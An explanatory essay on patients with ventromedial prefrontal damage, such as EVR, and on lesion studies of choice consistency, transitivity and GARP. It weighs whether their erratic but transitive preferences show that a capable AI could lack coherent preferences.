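# Damage to the brain's valuation system as evidence on whether coherent preferences need a dedicated system

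## The patients, the valuation system and the argument about AI

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. People with damage there often keep their memory, their language and most of their measured intelligence, but make ruinous decisions about money, work and other people. Some also choose inconsistently between simple options, such as two foods. A common explanation is that the brain has a dedicated valuation system, which works out how much each option is worth to the chooser, and that an injury can damage this system without impairing reasoning.

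That explanation may be relevant to forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some of them assume that very capable AI will have coherent preferences, meaning preferences that fit into a single ranking. The patients look like a counterexample, since they reason well but their preferences seem inconsistent.

### The region and the idea of subjective value

Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017), place the vmPFC in roughly the lower half of the prefrontal cortex's inner surface and the middle part of its underside. They warn that the region has no agreed borders. Many patient studies call much the same region the ventromedial frontal lobe, or VMF. The injuries come from tumor surgery, burst aneurysms, strokes and blows to the head, so two "vmPFC patients" may have lost overlapping but different tissue.

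Subjective value is how much an option is worth to the chooser at the moment of choice. Someone deciding between a concert ticket and a pair of shoes has no natural unit for comparing them. One influential hypothesis is that the brain converts the value of each to a common scale and then compares them. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) review the evidence for this "common neural currency" in *Economic and social values in the brain*. Brain imaging finds activity in the vmPFC, and in a deeper reward region called the ventral striatum, that tracks how much people value foods, money, music or artworks. Some of these signals also reflect drawbacks such as delay, effort and uncertainty.

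Imaging of this kind is only correlational, as the review points out. Activity in a region might track value closely even if the choice depends on something else. Damage allows a more direct test, which is why the debate relies so heavily on a few dozen patients. If people's choices change after they lose the region, it probably contributed to those choices.

### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the best-known modern case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was a successful 35-year-old accountant when doctors found a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. The surgery went well but damaged the underside and lower inner part of the frontal cortex on both sides. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, recount what followed. EVR went back to work after three months, then quit to invest in a building partnership with a former co-worker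 whom the company had fired, and lost all his savings. One employer after another dismissed him for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

He also struggled with small decisions. The original report, which Messimeris and colleagues quote, says he spent hours deciding where to dine. He would consider each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose one. Buying small items required similar research into brands and prices.

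None of this showed up on tests. Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory quotient of 140, on scales where 100 is average. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which patients with frontal damage often fail. The examiner keeps changing the sorting rule and the patient has to notice; EVR completed all six categories in 70 sorts. His judgment about other people's problems was sound as well. Loring and Meador cite a vignette in which a psychiatrist turns a patient away for having resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat the illness, not to judge the act. One evaluation concluded that he had no neurological problem and would benefit from psychotherapy.

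In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who is evidently the same man, since the tumor, the bankrupt partnership and the six categories in seventy sorts all match. The book adds closer tests of social reasoning. Elliot had to think of ways out of awkward situations, foresee the consequences of actions, and find the means to social goals such as making friends in a new neighborhood. He did as well as the comparison group overall, and better at considering consequences. But almost all of these tasks required him to reason about options without choosing one. At the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable ideas, he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

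Damasio concluded from this that the fault arose late, at or near the point of choice, and offered two guesses about its nature. Elliot's lack of feeling might have kept him from assigning different values to different options, which would leave his decision landscape "hopelessly flat". Or it might have made his mental landscape "too shifty" to last as long as a decision takes. A patient who sees every option as about equally good would dither, while one whose values keep changing might choose readily but choose differently next time. Damasio described the shifting landscape as a subtle defect of working memory, which would make the problem partly one of reasoning.

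Damasio offered another patient with vmPFC damage, whom he does not name, two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. For most of half an hour, the man listed reasons for and against each, including other engagements, possible weather and anything else one could reasonably bring up about a date. When the staff told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. Damasio explains this behavior with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings learned from past outcomes mark some options as good or bad, often before deliberation begins, and so reduce the number that reasoning has to consider. On this hypothesis, a person without these markers has to reason through everything, including whether the question deserves the time.

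The earliest of these cases is that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. His doctor reported that he had an excellent memory but would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles.

The case of EVR (Elliot) shows that one person can score highly on tests and still make disastrous decisions. It is weaker evidence about the vmPFC in particular, because his scans also showed destruction of the white matter deep in the right frontal lobe, well beyond that region.

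### What it means for preferences to be coherent

A woman is choosing soup, curry or salad for lunch. She prefers soup to curry if she would choose soup when offered only those two. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers soup to curry and curry to salad, she also prefers soup to salad.

A utility function gives each dish a number so that a diner always chooses the dish with the higher number, say 3 for soup, 2 for curry and 1 for salad. When she is choosing between dishes, only the order of the numbers matters, so 30, 2 and 1 would work just as well. When the outcome is uncertain, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose she can have either curry for certain or a coin toss between soup and salad. With 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as curry, so she should have no preference between them. With 30, 2 and 1, the toss has an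 expected utility of 15.5, so she should take it.

Now suppose she chooses soup over curry, curry over salad, and salad over soup. No utility function fits this choice cycle, because soup's number would have to be higher than itself. Preferences are coherent when a single ranking or utility function can represent them, and transitivity is the best-known condition for this. Choice variability, such as choosing soup today and curry tomorrow from the same pair, need not be incoherent, because her taste may have changed.

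Preferences can be coherent in this sense without being wise. A person can rank bad business partners consistently, so EVR's bankruptcy is not itself a sign of incoherent preferences.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the clinical findings yield an argument about AI.

1. Reasoning is spared. Patients such as EVR do well on tests of intelligence, memory and logic, and can lay out the options in a decision and their likely results.
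2. Valuation is damaged. The injury falls on a part of the brain that computes subjective value.
3. Choices become incoherent. The patients' choices no longer fit together as one ranking would.
4. So coherence needs a valuation system that reasoning cannot replace. If reasoning could do the job, these patients have enough of it left to have put their choices in order.
5. So a capable AI need not have coherent preferences, unless something in it does what the valuation system does in people.

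EVR is good evidence that reasoning can survive damage to the valuation system, but much weaker evidence that the damage makes choices incoherent, because his inability to choose a restaurant doesn't show that his choices were inconsistent. The claim of incoherence depends on group studies of choices between simple goods, and Messimeris and colleagues also report that patients' preferences are more variable but still transitive.

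The inference in step 4, that a function needs a brain system because damage to that system disturbs the function, is standard in neuropsychology. Researchers trust it most when they have what Damasio calls a double dissociation, in which damage at one site disturbs choice but not reasoning, and damage at another disturbs reasoning but not choice. If they have only half of that pattern, everyday choice may just be the harder task and suffer first from any injury.

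The conclusion about AI is only that capability does not guarantee coherent preferences, not that capable AI will be incoherent. Whatever makes an AI's preferences coherent could be a part that engineers add on purpose or one that training produces without their planning it, and it need not resemble cortex.

The rival view is that coherence comes with general intelligence. One argument for it assumes that being rational means maximizing the satisfaction of one's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) attributes this assumption to most work on making AI act in line with human values, and disputes it. If the assumption is right, a more intelligent agent, being more rational, should come closer to maximizing, which takes a coherent ranking. Another argument is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle can be drawn into a money pump, a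 series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it poorer. A clever enough agent should notice this and fix its preferences.

The two views differ on whether reasoning can make incoherent preferences coherent. EVR reasoned about restaurants for hours, and it did not help. Someone who thinks coherence comes with capability could reply that a human brain may divide up the work in a way that a machine need not copy, or that whatever the tests missed in EVR was part of intelligence. If coherence does come with capability, people can hope to predict a powerful AI by working out its goals and expecting it to pursue them in every situation. If it does not, a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still have preferences that change depending on when and how somebody asks.

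### The patients in writing about AI

Writers on AI have already used these patients to argue for rather different conclusions. *Caring Machines*, a short essay on the science website Edge, starts from Damasio's patient Elliot and concludes that people have little to fear from machines that think but do not feel. It argues that deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is an emotion, so a machine without emotions would solve problems but never decide anything. The essay compares such a machine to a severely depressed patient who expects no pleasure from anything, and predicts that the machine would stay "forever bedbound".

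This goes well beyond the five steps, which concern whether an agent's choices are coherent, not whether it makes any. The clinical evidence also casts doubt on the comparison with depression. Messimeris and colleagues cite a study of combat veterans in which damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain was not associated with a greater loss of pleasure, and gambling experiments in which patients enjoyed their winnings as much as other people did.

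*Alignment as Neural Integration* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats AI as a new layer of thinking on top of the human brain, comparable to the cortex. It presents the patients as a warning that such a layer reasons correctly but decides poorly when it loses its connection to the older systems that register what matters. The author proposes letting human values shape an AI's processing throughout, whereas current practice mostly adds them late in training or checks the output. The valuation system in this account belongs to the human users, so the post leaves open whether an AI would need its own.

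Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar case from memory in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He named no patient, but said a stroke or an accident had left a man without emotions. In his account, the man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is close to EVR's case, apart from the socks and the cause of the injury.

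Patel asked what the equivalent of emotion would be in machine learning, and Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. A value function forecasts future reward, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes. Sutskever explained that training often does without a value function, so the model takes thousands of steps and learns only from the score given to its final answer. He suggested that emotions, which are partly fixed by evolution, shape the human value function and may help make people effective agents. When Patel asked whether a model might learn the same thing from its initial training on huge amounts of text, Sutskever thought it could, but did not find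 it obvious.

He did not go as far as step 4, though. Later in the conversation he said that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, "just more slowly". He was talking about training AI systems, not brain damage, but if the same held for valuation in general, reasoning could replace the damaged system but would take longer.

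## Inconsistent choices in patients

The claim that vmPFC damage makes preferences incoherent comes mainly from three studies published between 2007 and 2012. The neurologist Lesley Fellows of McGill University worked on all three.

Earlier laboratory work relied heavily on a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Some decks pay well at first but lose money in the end, while others pay less and lose less. Most healthy people learn to prefer the safer decks, but vmPFC patients keep drawing from the losing ones. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, points out that the bad decks start out as the best ones, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When experimenters removed that feature, patients did as well as healthy people. The game therefore can't show whether patients have trouble valuing things or only trouble unlearning a preference.

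### Choosing between two items at a time

If vmPFC damage disturbs valuation itself, it should impair even simple choices that involve no risk, delay or learning. Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in decision making* (2007). In a short paper-and-pencil task, people made hypothetical choices between two foods, two colors or two famous people. Patients with vmPFC damage violated transitivity more often than healthy people and more often than frontal controls, who are patients with frontal lobe damage that spares the vmPFC.

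Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, ran a longer version on a computer. They tested 15 vmPFC patients, 8 frontal controls and 23 healthy people of similar age and education. The items were fruits, vegetables, colors, landscapes and puppies. They left out political figures because people with strong opinions about them would find the choices too easy. Each category had 12 items, and each participant saw every possible pair within a category, for 66 choices per category and 330 in all.

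Participants also did three perceptual tasks in the same format. They picked the older of two men, the longer of two lines drawn at random angles, or the color patch closer to pure blue. Someone who misunderstood the procedure or whose attention wandered should do badly on these as well.

### Scoring an error

Suppose a participant sees four fruits in all six possible pairs. She chooses mango over peach and plum, peach over plum and grapes, and plum over grapes. She then chooses grapes over mango, which is inconsistent with her earlier choices.

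1. Count how often she chose each fruit. Mango and peach have two wins each, and plum and grapes have one each.
2. Rank the fruits by their wins. Mango and peach tie for first place, and plum and grapes tie for third.
3. Go back through the six choices and count those in which a lower-ranked fruit beat a higher-ranked one. There is one, grapes over mango, so she has made one error.

Choices between tied fruits never count as errors, since a person who likes two fruits equally may pick either.

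Every error under this rule is part of at least one choice cycle. Here she took mango over peach, peach over grapes, and grapes over mango. But the measure is conservative, because it misses some cycles. In the cycle of soup, curry and salad, each dish wins once, so all three tie and the score is zero. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) emphasize a more serious limitation, which is that a count of this kind cannot distinguish people whose preferences are really circular from people whose preferences merely shift.

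A person with no preferences who tossed a coin for all 66 pairs would make errors on about 25% of them rather than 50%, because the ranking comes from the same choices. If the coin picks mango over peach, that choice gives mango one win. It counts as an error only if peach still outranks mango, which requires peach to win at least two more of its ten other pairs than mango wins of its own ten. The chance of that is about one in four.

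### The size of the deficit

The vmPFC patients made more preference errors than healthy people in all five categories, with the widest gaps for vegetables and puppies. The frontal controls did not differ reliably from the healthy group.

Henri-Bhargava and colleagues found that patients with damage on both sides of the brain made an average of 40 errors, those with damage only on the left 23.8, and those with damage only on the right 24.4. Each subgroup had five patients, so the average across all 15 was about 29 errors in 330 choices, or 9%. The difference between the subgroups was not statistically significant, and patients with larger injuries did not reliably make more errors.

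Healthy people make errors too. Yu and colleagues applied the same scoring to choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and counted errors in 9.9% of choices by vmPFC patients and 5.7% of choices by healthy people. Each person made 155 choices, so the averages were roughly 15 errors per patient and 9 per healthy person.

So the injury adds about four errors per hundred choices. Messimeris and colleagues call such effects small and note that the patients still make decisions readily. Even the patients in the 2012 study with damage on both sides averaged 12%, about half the rate of someone choosing by coin toss. One patient, whom the researchers single out as an extremely poor performer, made 59 errors, or 18%. More than four in five of that patient's choices still fit a single ranking.

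The data support only a difference of degree between the patients' consistency and that of healthy people. This matters for step 3 of the argument about AI, the claim that the patients' choices are incoherent. The claim is true if a single error counts as incoherence, but by that standard most healthy people probably have incoherent preferences too. If it means that the patients have practically no ranking of their options, it is false.

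### Is the deficit specific to valuation and to the vmPFC?

The argument also depends on the deficit being in valuation rather than a general tendency to make mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in summaries.

The three groups did not differ significantly on the perceptual tasks, although the vmPFC patients again made the most errors. A fairer test is whether their trouble with preferences was out of proportion to their trouble with perception. For each person, Henri-Bhargava and colleagues subtracted the average number of perceptual errors per category from the average number of preference errors. The difference was 3 for vmPFC patients, 1.5 for frontal controls and 1.1 for healthy people.

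They report this difference as significant, with a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. But they used one-tailed tests, which halve the p-value, because earlier work had predicted that the vmPFC patients would do worse. Without the halving, it would be about 0.095. A second analysis of the same contrast gives stronger evidence, with an unhalved p-value of about 0.04. So the patients probably do have a disproportionate problem with preferences, but this study alone doesn't establish that very firmly.

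The patients may also have done worse because the preference tasks were harder, since all three groups made more errors on them than on the perceptual tasks. The best evidence against this comes from the frontal controls, who had brain injuries of similar average size but did not make many more errors than healthy people on the same preference tasks.

But that answer depends on eight people, and the comparison between them and the vmPFC patients gave a p-value of exactly 0.05, again one-tailed. The difference did not hold up in the later experiment by Yu and colleagues, where ten frontal controls made errors on 9.1% of choices, almost as many as the vmPFC patients. Yu and colleagues suggest that including gambles may explain this, since other frontal regions seem to be involved in decisions about risk. Whatever the reason, it is no longer safe to assume that only vmPFC damage raises the error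 count.

### How long the choices took

The vmPFC patients in the 2012 study took about as long to choose as healthy people, unlike Damasio's patient EVR, who spent hours choosing a restaurant.

The patients' decision times also followed the normal pattern. People usually choose faster between two things they value very differently than between two they value about equally. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues measured the difference in value by how far apart two items were in each person's own ranking, and the patients, like everyone else, generally chose faster as that distance grew.

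The researchers use these times to choose between three explanations. If the injury made all options seem about equally good, patients should have been slower or faster throughout, or less affected by the distance between items. If it made them impulsive, they should have answered too soon. Neither explanation fits well. The third is that patients compare options normally, and each option has a distinct value at the moment of choice, but that value fluctuates from one trial to the next.

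This is close to Damasio's "too shifty" landscape and counts against his "hopelessly flat" one. The inference is tentative because it rests on finding no difference between small groups. If it is right, the patients can value things well on any one occasion but have trouble arriving at the same value twice.

### Choosing bundles under a budget

All of these pairwise choices were hypothetical, and none involved quantities or prices. *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used a method from economics that involves both. The method tests whether choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the condition that purchases under budgets must meet to be explainable as maximizing one utility function.

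Take a shopper who buys two goods, X and Y, on two days when the prices differ.

| | Cost of 2X and 4Y | Cost of 4X and 2Y | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: X costs $1, Y costs $2 | $10 | $8 | 2X and 4Y |
| Day 2: X costs $2, Y costs $1 | $8 | $10 | 4X and 2Y |

On day 1 the shopper spends $10 on 2X and 4Y. For $8 she could have had 4X and 2Y, with $2 left over for another Y. If she always prefers more to less, she must value 2X and 4Y more highly than 4X and 2Y, or she would have taken the cheaper bundle and added to it. On day 2 she spends $10 on 4X and 2Y when 2X and 4Y would have cost $8, so by the same reasoning she must value 4X and 2Y more highly. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

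Some utility function would fit her choices even if her tastes were odd, for example if she loved X and barely tolerated Y, or wanted them only in equal amounts. But no single function can explain her buying more of Y when Y is expensive and more of X when X is expensive, at these prices and in these amounts.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) also covers longer chains of choices. A purchase reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if the shopper bought A when she could have afforded B. Her choices violate GARP if a chain of such preferences leads from A to B but, on another occasion, she bought B when A was cheaper. Camille and colleagues describe GARP as the one necessary and sufficient condition for choices to be consistent with value maximization. Some utility function accounts for a whole set of choices if and only if the set satisfies GARP.

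According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers determine region of the brain necessary for making decisions* (2011), which carries the University of Pennsylvania's account of the study, each participant was given 11 sheets of paper and chose one bundle of juice boxes and chocolate bars from each. Every sheet listed at least two bundles, made up of kinds of juice and chocolate the participant had picked beforehand. The researchers promised to hand over one of the 11 chosen bundles at the end, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

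The bundles on each sheet implied a price, though none was shown. For example, a sheet might offer six juices and two chocolates, three juices and three chocolates, or four chocolates and no juice. Each extra chocolate means three fewer juices, so the implied price of a chocolate is three juices, and every bundle is worth 12 juices. The implied prices and the total budget changed from sheet to sheet.

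Suppose a man chooses two chocolates over six juices on one sheet, and two juices over six chocolates on another. These choices contradict each other because six chocolates are better than two, he preferred two chocolates to six juices, and six juices are better than two, so he should have chosen the six chocolates over the two juices.

All but one of the vmPFC patients made at least one inconsistent choice, and many made several, while most people in the control group made none. The contrast is more striking than in the pairwise studies, and the choices involved real food. But "at least one" is a low threshold, because even someone whose choices are only slightly unsteady has a fair chance of making one inconsistent choice in 11 sheets.

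The result is also weaker evidence about transitivity than its link with utility theory might suggest. When there are only two goods and a shopper can buy any combination along the budget line, every violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two purchases, like the one in the table, so checking longer chains of choices would not identify any more inconsistent shoppers. Short printed menus only approximate that setting, but the experiment was still mostly a test of whether one choice contradicted another. A patient who preferred chocolate on the third sheet and juice on the eighth would fail it without ever having had a circular preference.

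The three studies also share some patients. Seven of the 15 vmPFC patients in the 2012 study had also taken part in the budget experiment, and Henri-Bhargava and colleagues warn that the two results are not independent replications. Only three of the 15 had been in the 2007 study, and the 2012 findings stayed the same without them. The pairwise result therefore has one independent replication, but the budget result comes largely from patients whose pairwise choices are also part of the evidence.

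### How far reasoning is spared

The argument assumes that the patients reason normally. EVR's test scores fit this assumption well, but he was one unusually able man. The 2012 study gives average scores for groups.

| Average score | vmPFC patients | Frontal controls | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated IQ | 114 | 117 | 122 |
| General cognitive screening (out of 30) | 25.8 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
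| Attention (repeating digits backward) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Verbal fluency (words beginning with F, A or S) | 32 | 27 | 43 |

Healthy people did significantly better than both patient groups on the last three measures and reported fewer symptoms of depression. Some of the gap in general screening is an artifact, because the researchers accepted healthy volunteers only if they scored above 26, which the average vmPFC patient did not. The gaps in attention and fluency are harder to attribute to selection.

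These patients have fairly high estimated IQs but also some general impairment, as one might expect after a stroke or a tumor, so their reasoning is not perfectly intact. Comparing the two patient groups still supports a weaker version of the premise. The groups did not differ on any of these measures, yet only the vmPFC group chose inconsistently in this study. The general impairment they shared was apparently not enough to produce the errors.

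Across all participants, general screening scores were unrelated to the number of preference errors. Memory does not seem to explain the errors either. A person might appear consistent simply by remembering earlier answers, so poor memory could look like poor valuation. But on a difficult test of memory for faces, which only some participants took, the vmPFC patients scored 82% and the frontal controls 72%, even though the vmPFC patients made more preference errors.

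But standard tests can miss other problems. Fellows reports that vmPFC patients often do relatively well on traditional tests of executive function, the planning and control of behavior, but have difficulty with reversal learning. In a reversal task, the experimenter rewards one option and then switches the rewards without warning. The patients tend to keep choosing the first option. Those who do worse on this task also tend to function worse in everyday life. Whether this difficulty counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined, but an engineer would probably expect a capable agent to notice when an option is no longer rewarded.

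Other changes are not clearly impairments, and the overall pattern does not look like a general collapse of decision-making. In some gambling experiments that Fellows describes, vmPFC patients avoided risk less than healthy people and ended up with more money, because the usual caution reduced winnings in those games. The injury had no systematic effect on a standard test of how much people prefer money now to money later, which used hypothetical sums.

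Poor reversal learning and inconsistent preferences may also be separate deficits. Eight of the vmPFC patients in the 2012 study had also taken a reversal test. The patient with 59 preference errors scored near the healthy average, while the other seven showed a weak, statistically non-significant tendency for the two deficits to occur together. One patient is not conclusive evidence, but this case suggests that people can have very erratic preferences and still be able to learn from feedback.

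### The instructions

Step 4 of the argument, that reasoning cannot replace the valuation system, assumes the patients had some reason to make their choices consistent.

In the 2012 study, the researchers told participants to choose as quickly as they could without choosing at random, and to judge each pair in isolation. They said nothing about consistency. These instructions are sensible for measuring valuation because they discourage people from relying on memory or a strategy, but they also discourage the kind of reasoning that might have compensated for the injury. A patient could have ranked the twelve fruits once, kept the list in mind or on paper, and answered all 66 questions from it, but only by ignoring the instructions.

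The budget experiment is a fairer test, because participants could look back over their sheets and change their answers. Joseph Kable, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress that they "wanted to give people the best chance possible to be consistent" but did not want to make it obvious how. Most vmPFC patients still contradicted themselves. This is some evidence for step 4, but it is limited, because spotting a contradiction across 11 sheets with changing, unstated prices is difficult for anyone who has not been taught what to look for. The healthy participants were probably consistent because their tastes held steady from sheet to sheet, not because they reasoned their way to it.

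A direct test would explain to patients what makes a set of choices consistent, pay them for producing one, and count the remaining errors. If the errors fell to the level seen in healthy people, reasoning could produce consistent choices despite the damage, though perhaps slowly and with written notes. If the errors persisted in patients who understood the task and could check their own answers, step 4 would be much harder to reject.

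## Unstable preferences or intransitive ones

A patient who chooses mango over peach, peach over grapes, and then grapes over mango may have a circular preference, in which case she will tend to make the same choices whenever she is offered those pairs. Or she may have had a coherent ranking of the fruits each time she chose, but the ranking had changed by the third choice. The error counts in the earlier patient studies do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

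Whether the patient's preferences are circular or her ranking shifts matters for the argument about AI. If they are circular, her choices follow no ranking, as one might expect if she had lost the ability to value things. If her ranking shifts, she still values the fruits, but how much she values each one changes.

### Where cycles come from

A fixed circular preference may sound bizarre, but a simple rule can produce one. Take these three gambles.

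| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $28.00 | 7 in 24 |
| B | $25.20 | 9 in 24 |
| C | $22.40 | 11 in 24 |

A man choosing between two gambles takes the one with the bigger prize, unless their chances of winning differ by more than 2 in 24, in which case he takes the likelier win. Of three gambles, A has the biggest prize and C the best chance of winning, with B in between on both. He takes A over B and B over C, because the chances in each pair differ by only 2 in 24. The chances of A and C differ by 4 in 24, so he takes C over A. His preferences are intransitive but stable, and he will choose the same way tomorrow. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, trace this rule to Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that some people's choices between such gambles were intransitive.

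Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the other kind of cycle with a university lecturer who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers two of three meeting places, and the lecturer picks the one nearer to the room where she has been teaching.

- On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni center, and the library is closer than the coffee shop.
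- On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, and the coffee shop is closer than the alumni center.
- On Fridays she teaches across from the coffee shop, and the alumni center is closer than the library.

After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majority choices are circular, even though every choice followed a ranking by distance. The same thing can happen in elections, where three voters with consistent rankings can produce a circular majority, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. The woman's rankings on different days correspond to the three voters' rankings.

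Counting cycles does not solve the problem. Suppose someone's choices among 102 items follow a ranking except for one reversed pair. The choices contain one three-item cycle if the reversed items are two places apart in the ranking and 100 if they are the first and last, although only one answer departs from the ranking in either case.

### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and his co-authors favor a mixture model, in which every choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. The rankings can have any probabilities, and the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

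This sounds too flexible to be wrong, but it rules out a good deal. For any three items, the choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose a ranking gains a point for putting x above y, gains another for putting y above z, and loses one for putting x above z. A ranking that gains both points also puts x above z and loses one, so no ranking scores more than 1. The same limit holds for any mixture of rankings, in any proportions. The sum also cannot fall below 0, which is the same condition applied to a cycle running the other way.

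Four imaginary choosers show what the inequality can and cannot detect.

| Chooser | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle, followed 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | Fails |
| Noisy ranking of A, B, C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Passes |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Equal shares of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Passes |

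The fixed cycle fails by a wide margin, and the noisy ranking passes comfortably, as it should. The lecturer, who uses three rankings in equal shares, passes exactly at the limit even though her majority choices are circular. The coin-flipper has no preferences but still passes, because tossing a coin gives the same probabilities as drawing one of the six possible rankings at random each time.

Some people fail the test even though their majority choices are transitive. Regenwetter and his co-authors imagine a second lecturer, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices rank the three places A, B, C. But the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce her choices. If she ranked A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, she would do both on at least 80%, and would therefore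 choose A over C at least 80% of the time, but she does so only 70% of the time.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010), a technical companion to that article, shows that with up to five items, choice probabilities fit the mixture model if and only if every set of three items satisfies the inequality. For five items, that makes 20 conditions. With more items the inequality is no longer sufficient, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which applies this kind of test to language models, checks their choices against all 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles. The model permits about 67% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities for three items, 25% for four and only 5% for five.

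Regenwetter and his colleagues tried the test on 18 students, who chose between gambles from three sets of five, with every pair repeated 20 times. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the model significantly. Those two contained 29 and 46 cycles, while the other 52 contained between 0 and 55, so the number of cycles was almost no help in identifying which sets violated the model.

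### The test on patients

In 2022, Yu and colleagues used this method to test 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 10 frontal controls and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Jason Dana, one of the researchers, had helped develop the method.

Each of the three categories (artworks, chocolate bars and gambles) had five items, which made ten pairs. Participants saw each pair 15 times, for 450 choices in all. To make the choices close, the researchers picked artworks and chocolates of similar appeal and gambles with the same expected value. They also tried to keep people from repeating remembered answers by putting other pairs between repetitions, switching the items between left and right, and splitting the choices across two sessions, an average of about eight days apart.

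For each person and category, the researchers checked whether the ten choice percentages satisfied the triangle inequalities. If any inequality was violated, they tested whether chance could explain the size of the violation, using the usual 5% cutoff.

| Group | Tests | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC patients | 39 | 0 |
| Frontal controls | 30 | 1 |
| Healthy people | 60 | 5 |

No patient violated the model in any category. In 34 of the 39 tests, the patients' percentages satisfied every inequality outright, and the p-values for the other five ranged from 0.05 to 0.68. Yu and colleagues write that 124 of the 129 tests across all groups were consistent with the model, but their results table lists six violations, which leaves 123.

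The same patients still made more errors than healthy people by the older scoring method, which the researchers applied to a separate set of items, offering each pair once. Four of the patients made significantly more errors than healthy people when compared individually, and three of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the most erratic patients passed the test, so those who passed were not unusually mild cases.

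Yu and colleagues report the full percentages for those four patients, and they look more like unsteady rankings than circles. The four faced 120 pairs in total, and in 108 of them the patient more often chose the item that he or she ranked higher overall. Random choices would produce this in roughly 85 to 90 pairs. One patient chose the four better-liked artworks over the fifth 59 times out of 60. Another had a weak circle among three artworks, choosing D over C 10 times out of 15, C over E 12 times, and E over D 8 times. That gives a sum of exactly 1, the same as the lecturer's, and in any case 8 is as close to half as 15 choices allow.

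### How much more variable the patients were

To measure variability directly, Yu and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model to the repeated choices. This model treats a decision as a running tally that moves toward one of two thresholds, one per option. The tally drifts toward the option the person generally prefers, and drifts faster when the two options are further apart in that person's ranking, but random noise also moves it at every step. The first threshold it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there determines the response time. With more noise, the tally reaches the threshold for the less preferred option more often.

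The noise averaged 0.12 in the vmPFC patients, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in frontal controls. The difference from healthy people only just reached significance (p = 0.047), while the difference from frontal controls was much clearer. The groups did not differ reliably on any other model parameter, including drift speed.

The patients' response times are consistent with extra noise in the tally. When patients chose an item they generally ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people. Extra noise should speed up these choices because it makes the tally reach a threshold sooner, including the threshold for the lower-ranked item. A faster drift would speed up only the choices that agree with the ranking.

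This result is more specific to vmPFC damage than the error counts were. The frontal controls made almost as many errors as the vmPFC patients on the pairs they saw once, but they were the least variable group on the repeated pairs. Among the vmPFC patients, those with noisier decisions also tended to make more errors.

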